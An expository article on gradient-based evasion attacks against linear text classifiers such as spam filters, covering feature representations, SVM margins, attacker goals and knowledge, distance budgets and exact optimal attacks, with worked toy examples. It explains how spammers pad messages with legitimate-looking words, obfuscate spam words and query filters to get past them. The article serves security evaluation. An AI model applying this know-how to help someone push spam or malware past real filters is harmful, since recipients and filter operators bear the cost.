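# Gradient-based evasion of linear text classifiers under a feature-space distance budget

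## Text as feature vectors, linear classifiers and the evasion problem

A text classifier is a program that sorts documents into categories. A spam filter, for example, labels each incoming email as spam or ham (legitimate mail). A statistical filter learns to do this from messages that people have already labelled. A training procedure finds numerical weights that reproduce those labels as well as possible, and the filter applies the weights to new mail.

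In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek describe spammers who write "vi@gra" once filters have learned "Viagra", and who pad their messages with words typical of legitimate email. These are evasion attacks, in which the sender alters an input after training so that the classifier mislabels it. The gradient-based evasion attack idealizes this mathematically. The attacker directly changes the numbers that the filter uses to represent a message, but can move them only a limited distance. To lower the filter's spam score fastest, the attacker moves them in the direction opposite to the score's gradient. Determining whether any real email corresponds to the resulting numbers is a separate and harder problem.

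### From a message to a vector

A linear classifier needs a fixed-length list of numbers, but emails vary in length. The usual way to convert them is the bag-of-words representation, in which each word of a fixed vocabulary has one position in the vector, and the number there records whether or how often the word occurs in the message. For example, suppose the vocabulary is free, prize, click, meeting, project and regards, and the message is "Free prize! Click to claim your free gift". A binary vector records only which words are present, giving (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0). A count vector is (2, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0) because "free" occurs twice. Neither vector records "claim" or "gift", which are not in the vocabulary. Word order is also lost. *Feature extraction*, in the user guide for the Python library scikit-learn, gives the example of a statement and a question that contain the same five words and so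 have identical vectors.

Raw counts give too much influence to words that turn up everywhere. TF-IDF corrects for this by multiplying a word's count in the message by a measure of its rarity across messages, the inverse document frequency. In the default version of scikit-learn this is

idf(t) = ln[(1 + n) / (1 + df(t))] + 1,

where n is the number of messages in the training collection and df(t) is the number that contain the word t. Suppose the collection has 999 messages, with "free" in 199 of them, "click" in 99 and "prize" in 49. The three idf values are then 2.61, 3.30 and 4.00, and multiplying by the counts gives 5.22 for "free", 4.00 for "prize" and 3.30 for "click". Finally the library divides the whole vector by its Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of squares, in this case 7.36), and the message becomes (0.71, 0.54, 0.45, 0, 0, 0). "Free" occurs twice as often in it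 as "prize", but its value is only 1.3 times as large, because "free" is the commoner word.

Dividing by the length makes long and short messages comparable, but it also makes each feature's value depend on the others. If the sender adds "meeting" once, and "meeting" is as common as "click", the value of "free" drops from 0.71 to 0.65 even though "free" still appears just as many times.

Real vocabularies are much larger than six words. By scikit-learn's estimate, a collection of 10,000 short texts such as emails uses around 100,000 distinct words, while each text uses only 100 to 1,000. At least 99% of the entries in each vector are therefore zero, and such vectors are called sparse. Since zero is the minimum value, an attacker can only increase these features.

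The other common representation is the embedding, a dense vector of real numbers that a neural network or a learned lookup table assigns to a word or a whole message. Texts with similar meanings have vectors that are close together. Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues (2021) point out in *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* that no single coordinate stands for a word, and that only finitely many points in the space correspond to actual words.

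### The linear score

A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant b, the bias:

g(x) = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

If the score g(x) is zero or more the label is spam, and if it is negative the label is ham. Words typical of spam get positive weights and words typical of ham get negative ones. A toy filter over the six words above, with b = −0.5, makes the arithmetic easy to follow:

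| | free | prize | click | meeting | project | regards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −1.8 | −1.2 | −0.5 |
| Spam message | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Contribution | 1.20 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each feature in this filter is a word frequency rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The feature vector is not divided by its length, so one feature can change without affecting the others. The spam message's contributions total 2.15, and the bias lowers its score to 1.65, well on the spam side. A colleague's note asking "are you free for the project meeting?", with 0.5 for each of its three vocabulary words, scores −1.0 and passes the filter despite containing "free".

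If only "meeting" changes from 0 to 1 in the spam message, the score falls by 1.8 to −0.15, and the filter lets the message through even though it still contains "free", "prize" and "click". Because the score is a sum, a large enough negative term can cancel any positive terms, and attacks on linear filters exploit this.

Several training procedures produce a rule of this form. A naive Bayes filter estimates how much more often each word occurs in spam than in ham and adds up the logarithms of these ratios. Lowd and Meek note that this is equivalent to using a set of weights and a threshold. Logistic regression, which text researchers often call maximum entropy, and the linear support vector machine (SVM) each give another set of weights. Once w and b are known, the same attack works against all three.

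The SVM differs from other linear classifiers in how it chooses w and b. Each training message has a label y, which is +1 for spam and −1 for ham. The points where g(x) = 0 form a hyperplane, a flat surface that divides the feature space in two. If one hyperplane separates the training spam from the training ham, usually many do, and the SVM chooses the one whose distance to the nearest training message is greatest. That distance is the margin. When w and b are scaled so that the nearest messages score exactly +1 or −1, the margin equals 1/‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the Euclidean length of the weight vector, so maximizing the margin means minimizing ‖w‖.

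Real mail rarely separates so cleanly. The soft-margin SVM lets individual messages violate the margin at a price, and Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, write the training problem as

minimize ½‖w‖² + C Σ ξᵢ, subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0.

The slack ξᵢ measures how far message i falls short of a score of 1 on the correct side of the boundary. The smallest slack that satisfies both conditions is the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − yᵢg(xᵢ)). A training spam message that scores 1.65 has zero loss. One that scores 0.4 has a loss of 0.6, even though the classifier labels it correctly, and one that scores −0.15 has a loss of 1.15. The constant C sets the weight of these losses relative to the width of the margin. The formula doesn't account for an attacker. It fits the margin to mail as it was when collected,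 and a spammer can alter any message to move it across the margin.

### Two error rates

The false-positive rate is the share of ham that the filter labels spam, and the false-negative rate is the share of spam that it labels ham. Moving the threshold lowers one rate and raises the other. If the six-word filter flagged messages scoring −0.2 or more, instead of 0 or more, it would catch more spam but also block more ham.

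Operators of spam filters usually consider blocking a legitimate message worse than missing a spam message. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) tested naive Bayes filters under different penalties for blocking legitimate messages, using Ling-Spam, a collection of 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. When the penalty was 10 times that for missing a spam message, the filter missed 94 spam messages and blocked 2 legitimate ones. At 1,000 times, it missed 165 and blocked 1. Even without an attack, blocking one fewer legitimate message raised the false-negative rate from 20% to 34%.

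When spammers evade a classifier, its false-negative rate rises but its false-positive rate stays the same, because honest senders don't change how they write. The operator can respond by lowering the threshold, but the classifier will then mark more legitimate messages as spam.

### What the attacker wants, can do and knows

How secure a filter is depends on what we assume about its attacker. The commonly used assumptions cover the attacker's goal, capability and knowledge, and come from *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), the online edition of a 2013 paper.

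The attacker wants the classifier to label a spam message as ham, which it does for any score below zero. But a message that scores just below zero is easy to catch. The altered spam above, at −0.15, would be caught if the operator lowered the threshold to −0.2. Biggio and colleagues therefore assume that the attacker wants the lowest score the distance budget allows.

As for capability, the attacker can alter messages at test time but has no access to the training data, and can alter them only so far. The changed vector x must stay within a distance d_max of the original vector x⁰. In spam filtering this budget is a stand-in for the need to keep the sales pitch legible. Features also have ranges, and some of them the attacker can only increase. Put together, the problem reads

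minimize g(x), subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max and every feature within its allowed range,

where d is whatever measure of distance suits the application.

An attacker who can reach the training data can use a different attack, poisoning. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy published by the US standards agency NIST (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), places poisoning in the training stage and evasion after deployment. Poisoning changes the w and b used to compute the score, whereas evasion changes only x. For instance, someone could send a spam filter's operator many junk messages containing the words "meeting" and "project". If the operator labels them spam and retrains the filter, the weights of those words rise and the filter starts blocking real meeting invitations.

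The last thing to specify is what the attacker knows about the classifier. Under perfect knowledge, or the white-box setting, the attacker knows the vocabulary, the type of classifier and the trained values of w and b. Under limited knowledge, the attacker knows the features and the type of classifier but not the weights. The attacker can then collect similar mail, label it, preferably with the target filter's own verdicts, train a surrogate classifier on it and attack the surrogate. Few real spammers have perfect knowledge, but evaluators assume it because it gives the worst case and because, as Biggio and colleagues argue in the 2014 chapter on SVMs, a defense that depends on a secret can fail when the secret gets out.

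Lowd and Meek measured how much protection the secret gives in the meantime. They tested a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter, both trained on 500,000 labelled messages from Hotmail users and set to a false-positive rate of 10%. Their attacker only adds words, and they estimated how many it takes to get half of the blocked spam through. A passive attacker never sees the filter's verdicts and has to guess which words to add. Random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, plausibly because so much spam already contained random padding. Words frequent in ordinary English but rare in spam worked far better.

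An active attacker can send test messages and see which ones get through the filter. The attacker starts with one legitimate message and one spam message, then changes the first into the second one word at a time until the filter labels it spam. The resulting message is only just on the spam side. Any dictionary word that makes the filter label this message legitimate again when added is a good word. A longer search also ranks the good words by strength.

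| Attack | Naive Bayes: words (test messages) | Maximum entropy: words (test messages) |
|---|---|---|
| Passive, best word list | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| Active, first good words found | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Active, strongest good words | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

An attacker needed to add only nine words to a message, but finding them took nearly 69,000 test emails, which is a lot for anyone who isn't sending millions of messages. Before the attack, the maximum entropy filter was more accurate than the naive Bayes filter, with 31% fewer false negatives, but it was easier to beat for an attacker who could query it. This was because of how the filters weighted words. The strongest ham word in the maximum entropy filter supplied 63% of the score change a typical blocked message needed to get through, compared with 13% for the strongest word in the naive Bayes filter.

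In a companion paper, *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) proved that when features are continuous, an attacker can estimate a linear classifier's weights as closely as desired, up to a common scale, with a number of queries that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. Yes-or-no features are harder because deciding whether a given feature can ever affect the verdict is NP-complete, meaning that no efficient general method is known. Even so, their procedure finds an evading message with at most twice the minimum number of changes. The proofs assume that the attacker can submit any feature vector, which a sender of real email cannot quite do. With that reservation, hiding a linear filter's weights does little more than force the attacker to make queries.

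### From word lists to gradients

*Wild Patterns*, a 2018 survey by Biggio and Roli, traces research on the problem to a 2004 paper by Dalvi and colleagues. They treated spam filtering as a game in which the spammer, who knows the filter completely, looks for the set of changes that gets a message through with the least effort. If every added word takes the same effort, the spammer should start with the words that most strongly indicate legitimate mail. With up to 20 added words per message, all 481 spam messages in Ling-Spam got past a naive Bayes filter that had previously missed 94. A second filter, built to anticipate this strategy, missed only 93, but it knew the spammer's methods and how much effort each change took. The following year, Lowd and Meek objected that perfect knowledge of the filter is unrealistic, which Dalvi and colleagues had more or less conceded, and proposed attacks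 that query the filter instead.

All these attacks rely on a linear filter giving each word one fixed weight. A nonlinear classifier has no such weights to rank, and for a while this seemed to protect it. Biggio and Roli recall that in 2013 Šrndić and Laskov reported that their most aggressive attack on a nonlinear SVM for detecting malicious PDF files had worked on just 0.025% of the files, which they credited to the nonlinearity. The gradient formulation of Biggio and colleagues, tested on PDF malware the same year, works on any classifier with a differentiable score. The gradient of g gives, at any point, the small change that lowers the score fastest. For a linear classifier it is w everywhere, so ranking words by weight is a special case. For a nonlinear SVM or a neural network it changes as x moves, so the attacker has to proceed in steps. Šrndić and Laskov later used this method and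 found that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable after all.

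## The distance budget and the feature range

The gradient gives the attacker a direction to move in, and two constraints determine how far the attack can go. In full, the problem is

minimize g(x)
subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max
and x_lb ≤ x ≤ x_ub,

where x⁰ is again the original vector. Below the distance budget stands the box constraint, which applies to each feature separately: xᵢ has to stay between a lower and an upper bound of its own. The vectors that satisfy both constraints form the feasible set. Biggio and Roli state evasion this way for classifiers in general, and the same two constraints appear in SecML-Torch's *Targeted vs. Untargeted PGD attacks*, a tutorial for a software library that runs such attacks.

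### Lowest score or shortest distance

Other researchers turn the problem around and look for the smallest change that works. Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks*, write this minimum-distance attack as

minimize d(x, x⁰) subject to g(x) < 0.

The attacker stops just past the boundary. The distance covered to reach the boundary is the message's minimum evasion distance, which *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) calls the minimal adversarial cost, a term taken from Lowd and Meek. A score of exactly zero still means spam, so when features are continuous the attacker has to exceed this distance, but by as little as desired.

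A maximum-confidence attack pushes the score as low as the budget allows. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) call this a fixed-budget attack and the minimum-distance version a minimum-norm attack. They treat the two as different trade-offs between the classifier's loss and the size of the change.

The six-word filter, whose spam message scores 1.65, shows why the choice matters. Suppose the attacker can only add words. A minimum-distance attacker raises "meeting" from 0 to 0.92, which brings the score to about −0.01, and stops. An operator can catch this message by lowering the threshold to −0.02, while blocking almost no additional ham. An attacker who uses a budget that allows a total change of 2 raises both "meeting" and "project" to 1, and the score falls to −1.35. The colleague's note about the project meeting scores −1.0, so any threshold low enough to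 catch this spam also blocks the note.

This is why Biggio and colleagues prefer the maximum-confidence attack. Biggio and Roli go further and call it a misconception that attackers should change their inputs as little as possible. They trace the idea to work on image classifiers by Szegedy and colleagues, who wanted to know how unstable neural networks were and so were right to look for the smallest damaging change. A low score also helps an attacker who doesn't know the target's weights and works on a surrogate. The two classifiers never agree exactly, and Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) point out in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* that an input the surrogate misclassifies with high confidence is more likely to fool the target too.

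As long as the threshold stays fixed, though, the same messages can evade under both attacks, namely those whose minimum evasion distance is within the budget. Biggio and Roli write that minimally changed examples support guarantees only against an average amount of change. That is true if the evaluator reports only the average distance, as in the "hardness of evasion" measure that Zhang and colleagues use. An evaluator who keeps the distance for every message can calculate the share that can evade at any budget. The distances don't show how far below the threshold a message's score can go, which the operator needs to know before moving the threshold.

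### Four distances

Let δ = x − x⁰ be the change to the vector. Nearly all work on evasion measures the size of δ in one of four ways.

| Distance | Formula | Meaning for word features |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | number of features with δᵢ ≠ 0 | how many vocabulary words the attack touches |
| ℓ1 | Σ\|δᵢ\| | total change, added up over all words |
| ℓ2 | √(Σδᵢ²) | Euclidean (straight-line) change |
| ℓ∞ | max \|δᵢ\| | largest change to any single word |

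For binary features, the ℓ0 and ℓ1 distances are equal because each changed feature changes by exactly 1. The ℓ2 distance is the square root of the number of changed features. In *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014) let the attacker of a spam filter insert or obfuscate up to a fixed number of words. They write this limit as a sum of absolute changes, which equals the number of words changed.

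With word counts, the distances can differ. If a spammer adds "meeting" five times, the ℓ0 distance is 1 and the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distances are all 5. If the spammer adds five different new words once each, ℓ0 and ℓ1 are both 5, ℓ2 is 2.24 and ℓ∞ is 1. In both cases the ℓ1 distance is the number of words added, which fits Nelson and colleagues' description of ℓ1 as a natural measure of edit distance for spam.

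*On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* (Demontis, Russu and colleagues, 2017) calls attacks with an ℓ1 budget sparse and attacks with an ℓ2 budget dense. Three changes to the six-word spam message, all with the same ℓ1 distance, show why.

| Change | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | Fall in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "meeting" up by 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.6 | 1.08 |
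| Each ham word up by 0.2 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.2 | 0.70 |
| Each ham word up and each spam word down by 0.1 | 6 | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.1 | 0.75 |

Any of these changes is within an ℓ1 budget of 0.6, and the attacker does best by putting the whole budget into one heavily weighted word. The ℓ2 distance squares each change before adding them up, so small changes add very little to it. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 0.6 can enlarge the six changes in the last row from 0.1 to 0.245 each, which lowers the score by 1.84, enough to evade the filter. Using the same budget on "meeting" alone leaves the score at 0.57, and the message is still blocked. The names describe what the best attack tends to look like. An ℓ1 budget allows small changes to many words but gives the attacker no reason to make them.

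Demontis and Russu's group matches each type of attack to a kind of data. Someone altering an image may prefer to shift every pixel slightly, which produces a faint blur, instead of changing a few pixels completely, which leaves visible specks. Someone altering a text usually wants to change as few words as possible, so an ℓ1 or ℓ0 distance usually fits better.

An ℓ∞ budget is the least suitable for word features because it limits how much each feature changes but not how many features change. With counts, an ℓ∞ budget of 1 lets the attacker add every word in the vocabulary once, which could mean adding 100,000 words to a 200-word email, but it doesn't allow adding "meeting" twice. With binary features, a budget below 1 rules out every edit and a budget of 1 allows all of them at once. The distance makes sense for images because viewers may not notice a tiny change to each pixel, but a reader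 would certainly notice thousands of extra words in an email.

### Where the bounds come from

The box for a binary feature is a matter of logic. The word is either present or absent, so the bounds are 0 and 1. (The box also contains values such as 0.4, which no message produces.)

Counts have a lower bound of 0 but no inherent upper bound, since a sender can paste the same word a thousand times. Evaluators therefore take an upper limit from data. In experiments on PDF malware, where the features count keywords in a file, Biggio and colleagues capped every feature at 100, close to the 95th percentile, so that a few extreme files would not dominate. Demontis, Russu and colleagues set each keyword's limit to its highest value in the training files.

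Capping each feature at its maximum in the training data has a large effect on the result, because an attack on a linear classifier with an ℓ1 budget keeps raising the same feature until it reaches the bound. The cap is a property of the data and has little to do with what an attacker can do. Nothing stops a spammer from repeating "meeting" more often than any training message did, and if the filter has no matching limit, the score keeps falling. An evaluation that uses this cap can therefore make the filter look safer than it is. The designer can remove the discrepancy by having the filter apply the same cap to counts before scoring them.

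Before a TF-IDF vector is divided by its Euclidean length, its values are word counts multiplied by a constant for each word, so they behave like counts. After the division, every value lies between 0 and 1. But a word reaches 1 only in a message that contains no other vocabulary word, so the box from 0 to 1 is much too large. With 100,000 features, its farthest corner has a length of about 316, while every nonempty document's vector has a length of 1. Capping each word at its largest value in training gives a tighter box, although even that box contains many vectors of the wrong length. Embedding coordinates have no natural limits, so their ranges also have to come from data.

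### When the attacker can only add

In many applications the attacker can add features more easily than remove them. Biggio and colleagues explain that deleting an embedded object from a PDF may corrupt the file, whereas appending new ones is easy. They therefore require x⁰ ≤ x, which raises each feature's lower bound from zero to its original value. SecML's *Android Malware Detection*, a tutorial on attacking a linear SVM with binary features, does the same for phone apps, where removing a component can break the malicious function but requesting an extra permission breaks nothing. In the code, setting the lower bound to the original vector permits only additions, and setting it to 0 permits removals as well.

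For binary features, the additions-only constraint keeps every word already in the message at 1, because its lower and upper bounds are now both 1. The six-word filter has fractional features, so the attacker could still raise the spam words, but that would only increase the score. Without the constraint or a distance limit, the attacker could remove all three spam words, raise all three ham words to 1 and reach a score of −4.0. With the constraint, the spam words still contribute 2.15, so the lowest possible score is −1.85. Reaching it takes a total change of 3, so an ℓ1 budget above 3 brings no further gain.

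Spammers can remove features as well as add them. Zhang and colleagues give the example of writing "cheap" as "che@p", which sets the feature for "cheap" to zero but leaves the word readable to a human. Biggio, Fumera and Roli therefore let their attacker switch features in both directions. The additions-only constraint models a spammer who pads a message and leaves the original text alone, so an evaluation that uses it doesn't test misspellings.

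The rule that no feature may fall doesn't work on TF-IDF vectors of unit length, because the only document vector that satisfies it is the original. If no feature of x is smaller than in x⁰ and at least one is larger, then x is longer than x⁰, and the two can't both have length 1. In the earlier example, adding "meeting" to a message breaks the rule because it lowers the value of "free". An evaluator who wants an additions-only attack on such a filter should apply the rule to the word counts and recompute the TF-IDF values after each change.

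Some attacks don't need the changed vector to match a document. *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection* (2025) describes changing the TF-IDF vectors of spam emails by projected gradient descent, a method that takes small steps and returns to the feasible set after each one. The attacker uses the changed vectors only to find the words whose features change most when an attack succeeds, then adds those words to real emails.

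### The same number, different budgets

A budget of 3 can mean very different things. On binary features, an ℓ1 budget of 3 allows three changed words and an ℓ2 budget of 3 allows nine. The scaling of the features matters just as much. Take the message "Free prize! Click to claim your free gift" and add the word "meeting" once, assuming as before that it is as common as "click":

| Representation | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 |
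|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Counts | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Counts divided by a training maximum of 20 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| TF-IDF, before division by length | 1 | 3.30 | 3.30 |
| TF-IDF, after division by length | 4 | 0.56 | 0.42 |

With an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the attacker can't make this edit on binary features, plain counts or undivided TF-IDF values. On the divided counts, the same budget allows ten copies of the word. In the last row, ℓ0 no longer counts edited words, because one new word also changes the values of the three already there. A budget therefore means little unless the evaluator also states the norm and the scaling.

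In unit-length TF-IDF, the effect of an edit also depends on the message's length. If the vector before scaling were ten times as long, as it might be for a full-page email, the attacker would have to add 100 different new words like "meeting", once each, to move the final vector by the same 0.42. The budget limits the proportion of new material, so the attacker can add much more to a long email.

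There is a ceiling as well. For two vectors x and z of length 1,

‖x − z‖² = ‖x‖² + ‖z‖² − 2x·z = 2 − 2x·z.

TF-IDF values are never negative, so x·z can't be negative, and the distance between two unit-length vectors is at most √2, or about 1.41. Two documents are exactly that far apart when they have no vocabulary words in common. An ℓ2 budget of √2 or more therefore allows any document, so the attacker could replace the spam with a weather report. Raising the budget past √2 adds only vectors that no document produces. If an attack on these features needs a budget of 2 to succeed, the evading vectors it finds beyond √2 don't correspond to any message.

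Budgets well below the ceiling can also allow large changes. At a distance of 1, the product x·z is 0.5. A spammer who only appends new words reaches this distance when the squared TF-IDF values of the new words, before division by length, add up to three times the sum for the original words, and by then most of the email is padding.

### Distance and meaning

The budget is supposed to keep the attacked message useful to its sender. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (2022) describes such limits as a way to keep a change imperceptible and to preserve the meaning of the original. For text, the distance between word vectors is a poor measure of either.

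Two messages can be very close in feature space and mean different things. *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) contains 108,463 pairs of sentences that share most of their words, only some of which are paraphrases. One example pairs "flights from New York to Florida" with "flights from Florida to New York". A bag-of-words representation gives both phrases the same vector, so the distance between them is zero under every norm, even though the flights go in opposite directions. The survey *Towards a Robust Deep Neural Network in Texts* (2019) also notes that replacing a word with a similar one can give the same ℓ0 distance as replacing it with its opposite.

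One remedy is to restrict the allowed changes before measuring their size. *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2022) defines the ℓ0 distance as the number of substituted words, but each substitute has to come from a list of candidates that keep the meaning. This number isn't directly comparable with an ℓ0 distance between bag-of-words vectors, because one substitution changes two features if both words are in the vocabulary and each occurs once. The original word's feature falls to zero and the substitute's rises.

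Messages can also be far apart and mean the same thing. "Claim your free prize now" and "Collect the gift we are giving away today" have no words in common, so their unit-length vectors are √2 apart, the maximum distance between two documents. *Improving Paraphrase Detection with the Adversarial Paraphrasing Task* (2021) describes a deliberate search for paraphrases that overlap as little as possible in their wording. Padding can also move the vector a long way, without any rewriting. A spammer can put several paragraphs of ordinary correspondence below the sales pitch, and the reader still sees the whole pitch at the top of the email.

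These cases suggest measuring how hard a change is for the attacker instead of how far it moves the vector. Biggio and colleagues already say that the distance should reflect the attacker's effort. Nelson and colleagues give each feature a weight cᵢ for how hard it is to change, so that the ℓ1 distance becomes Σcᵢ|δᵢ|. Their example of a feature with a high weight is the web address in a spam message, which the spammer can hardly remove because the message exists to advertise it. An infinite weight forbids any change, as does setting both of a feature's bounds to its original value. The 2022 work on tabular data replaces the distance with a cost that need not depend on the size of the change. In a spam filter, such a cost could be high for removing "prize" and close to zero for adding "meeting".

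Someone has to estimate how much each change should count against the budget, and a bad estimate can distort an evaluation. But an ordinary distance also counts some changes more than others. With TF-IDF values before division by length, each added "meeting" uses 3.30 of an ℓ1 budget and each added "prize" uses 4.00 because "prize" is rarer in the training mail, even though typing either word takes a spammer about the same effort.

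## The exact optimum against a linear classifier

An attacker who knows w and b can calculate the best vector without searching for it. Each of the four distances has its own short procedure, and all four procedures work because the gradient of a linear score is the same at every point.

### One gradient everywhere

The gradient of g lists how fast the score rises as each feature rises. Since g(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b, raising xᵢ by some amount raises the score by wᵢ times that amount, so the gradient is w. In the six-word filter, raising "meeting" by 0.1 lowers the score by 0.18, regardless of its starting value or the other words in the message. Some SVM software stores a set of training messages with a multiplier for each instead of storing w. Biggio and colleagues show that for a linear SVM the gradient is the sum of those messages, each times its label and its multiplier, which equals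 w. A logistic regression filter may report a probability instead of the score. The gradient of that probability varies in length but always points in the direction of w, and the lowest score gives the lowest probability, so the best attack is the same.

A change δ therefore has the same effect wherever it starts:

g(x⁰ + δ) = g(x⁰) + w·δ.

The attacker minimizes w·δ over the allowed changes δ. Under an ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞ budget, these changes form a convex set, meaning that the line segment between any two of them contains only allowed changes. The set stays convex if each feature is also limited to a range, because those limits form a box, which is convex, and the intersection of two convex sets is convex.

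Every local minimum of a linear function on a convex set is also a global minimum. Suppose the attacker stops at x while some allowed vector y has a lower score. Every point on the line from x to y is allowed, and the score falls steadily along it, so even a small step towards y lowers the score. The attacker can therefore get stuck only at a global minimum, although several points may tie for it. This guarantee does not hold for nonlinear classifiers, and Biggio and colleagues warn that the descent can end in a flat region where the filter may still block the message.

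The argument also fails when the allowed set isn't convex. With an ℓ0 budget of 1, the attacker may change "meeting" or "project", but the point halfway between the two resulting vectors changes both. Binary features have the same problem because halfway between 0 and 1 is 0.5, which isn't an allowed value. Unit-length TF-IDF vectors do too, since the midpoint of two different ones has length less than 1. The ℓ0 and binary problems still have easy exact solutions, for a different reason given below.

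### The distance to the boundary

Without a box, the minimum evasion distance follows from one division. A blocked message has to lose g(x⁰) points, so what matters is how many points a change of size 1 can remove. The largest possible number is called the dual norm of w, written ‖w‖∗. *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* (2024) defines it as the highest value of w·δ over all δ of size at most 1. A change of size d removes at most d‖w‖∗ points, and some change of that size removes exactly that many, so the minimum evasion distance is

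d_min = g(x⁰) / ‖w‖∗.

Each way of measuring the change has its own dual norm.

| Distance | Dual norm of w | Best change | Six-word filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | largest \|wᵢ\| | one feature, the one with the largest \|wᵢ\| | 1.65 / 2.0 = 0.825 |
| ℓ2 | √(Σwᵢ²) | every feature, in proportion to its weight | 1.65 / 3.38 = 0.488 |
| ℓ∞ | Σ\|wᵢ\| | every feature, by the same amount | 1.65 / 7.5 = 0.22 |

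One unit of ℓ1 budget lowers the score by at most the largest absolute weight. One unit of ℓ∞ budget can move every feature by 1, which lowers the score by at most the sum of the absolute weights. The ℓ2 norm is its own dual, so one unit of ℓ2 budget lowers the score by at most the ℓ2 norm of the weights, which lies between the other two limits. All three limits follow from Hölder's inequality, |w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖_q ‖δ‖_p with 1/p + 1/q = 1. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) uses this pairing of norms to give the distance for every ℓp norm with p ≥ 1.

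For the ℓ2 distance, the formula has a geometric meaning. The shortest way to a flat boundary is perpendicular to it, and Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, write the resulting change as

δ = −g(x⁰) w / ‖w‖².

In the six-word filter, the optimal change to each feature is −0.144 times its weight. "Free" falls by 0.29, "meeting" rises by 0.26, and "regards" rises by 0.07. The SVM margin, 1/‖w‖, is the distance to the decision boundary from a training message that scores exactly 1.

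Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, prove a related bound for any classifier with a continuous gradient. The bound is the gap between the two classes' scores divided by the largest dual norm of that gap's gradient nearby. For a neural network, no attack within this distance can succeed, but the minimum distance for a successful attack may be much larger. For a linear classifier, the gradient is the same everywhere, so the bound equals that minimum.

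The three distances become very different as the vocabulary grows. Suppose a filter has 100,000 words, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, and a message scores 1.65. The message's distance from the boundary is 165 in ℓ1, 0.52 in ℓ2 and 0.00165 in ℓ∞.

All these numbers are calculated without limiting features to their valid ranges. In the six-word filter, the best ℓ1 change lowers "free" by 0.825, from 0.6 to −0.225, but a word's frequency can't be negative. Limiting each feature to its range can only remove options from the attacker, so the formula still gives a distance below which evasion is impossible, but the true minimum may be larger.

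For real text, the distance needed to evade the filter is usually larger than the dual-norm formula gives, because most spam words don't occur in any given spam message. Their values are already zero and can't fall, but the dual norm still includes their weights. If half the words in the 100,000-word filter have positive weights and the message contains only a few hundred words, nearly half the features are useless to the attacker, and the ℓ2 distance is about 0.74 instead of 0.52. The toy filter doesn't show this effect because its spam message contains all three spam words.

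### Spending an ℓ1 budget

With a box, the attacker needs to know each feature's room, rᵢ, which is how far the feature can move in the direction that lowers the score. This is the distance to the lower bound if the feature's weight is positive and to the upper bound if it is negative. In the six-word spam message, "free", "prize" and "click" have room of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, and each ham word has room of 1.

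The best attack with an ℓ1 budget is greedy. The attacker moves the feature with the largest absolute weight until it reaches its bound, then does the same with the next largest, and continues until the budget runs out, usually before the last feature reaches its bound.

An exchange argument shows that the greedy attack is optimal. Suppose an attack moves some feature j while a feature i with a larger absolute weight still has room. Shifting a small amount ε of the change from j to i keeps the total change the same and both features within their bounds, but lowers the score by a further ε(|wᵢ| − |wⱼ|), so the original attack was not optimal. An attack is also suboptimal if it leaves budget unspent while a feature with a nonzero weight has room, or if it moves a feature in the wrong direction. The greedy attack is therefore the only optimum, apart from ties between equal weights. *Mind the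 Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) proves the same result for images, where each pixel lies between 0 and 1.

In the six-word filter the greedy attack proceeds like this:

| Feature moved to its bound | Room | Total ℓ1 change so far | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "free", down | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.45 |
| "meeting", up | 1.0 | 1.6 | −1.35 |
| "prize", down | 0.5 | 2.1 | −2.10 |
| "project", up | 1.0 | 3.1 | −3.30 |
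| "click", down, and "regards", up | 1.4 | 4.5 | −4.00 |

The score crosses zero during the second step. After "free" reaches zero, 0.45 points remain, and raising "meeting" by 0.25 removes them. The minimum ℓ1 distance inside the box is therefore 0.6 + 0.25 = 0.85, slightly more than the 0.825 that the dual norm gives. Each further unit of budget removes fewer points than the last, because the attacker has already used the heaviest weights.

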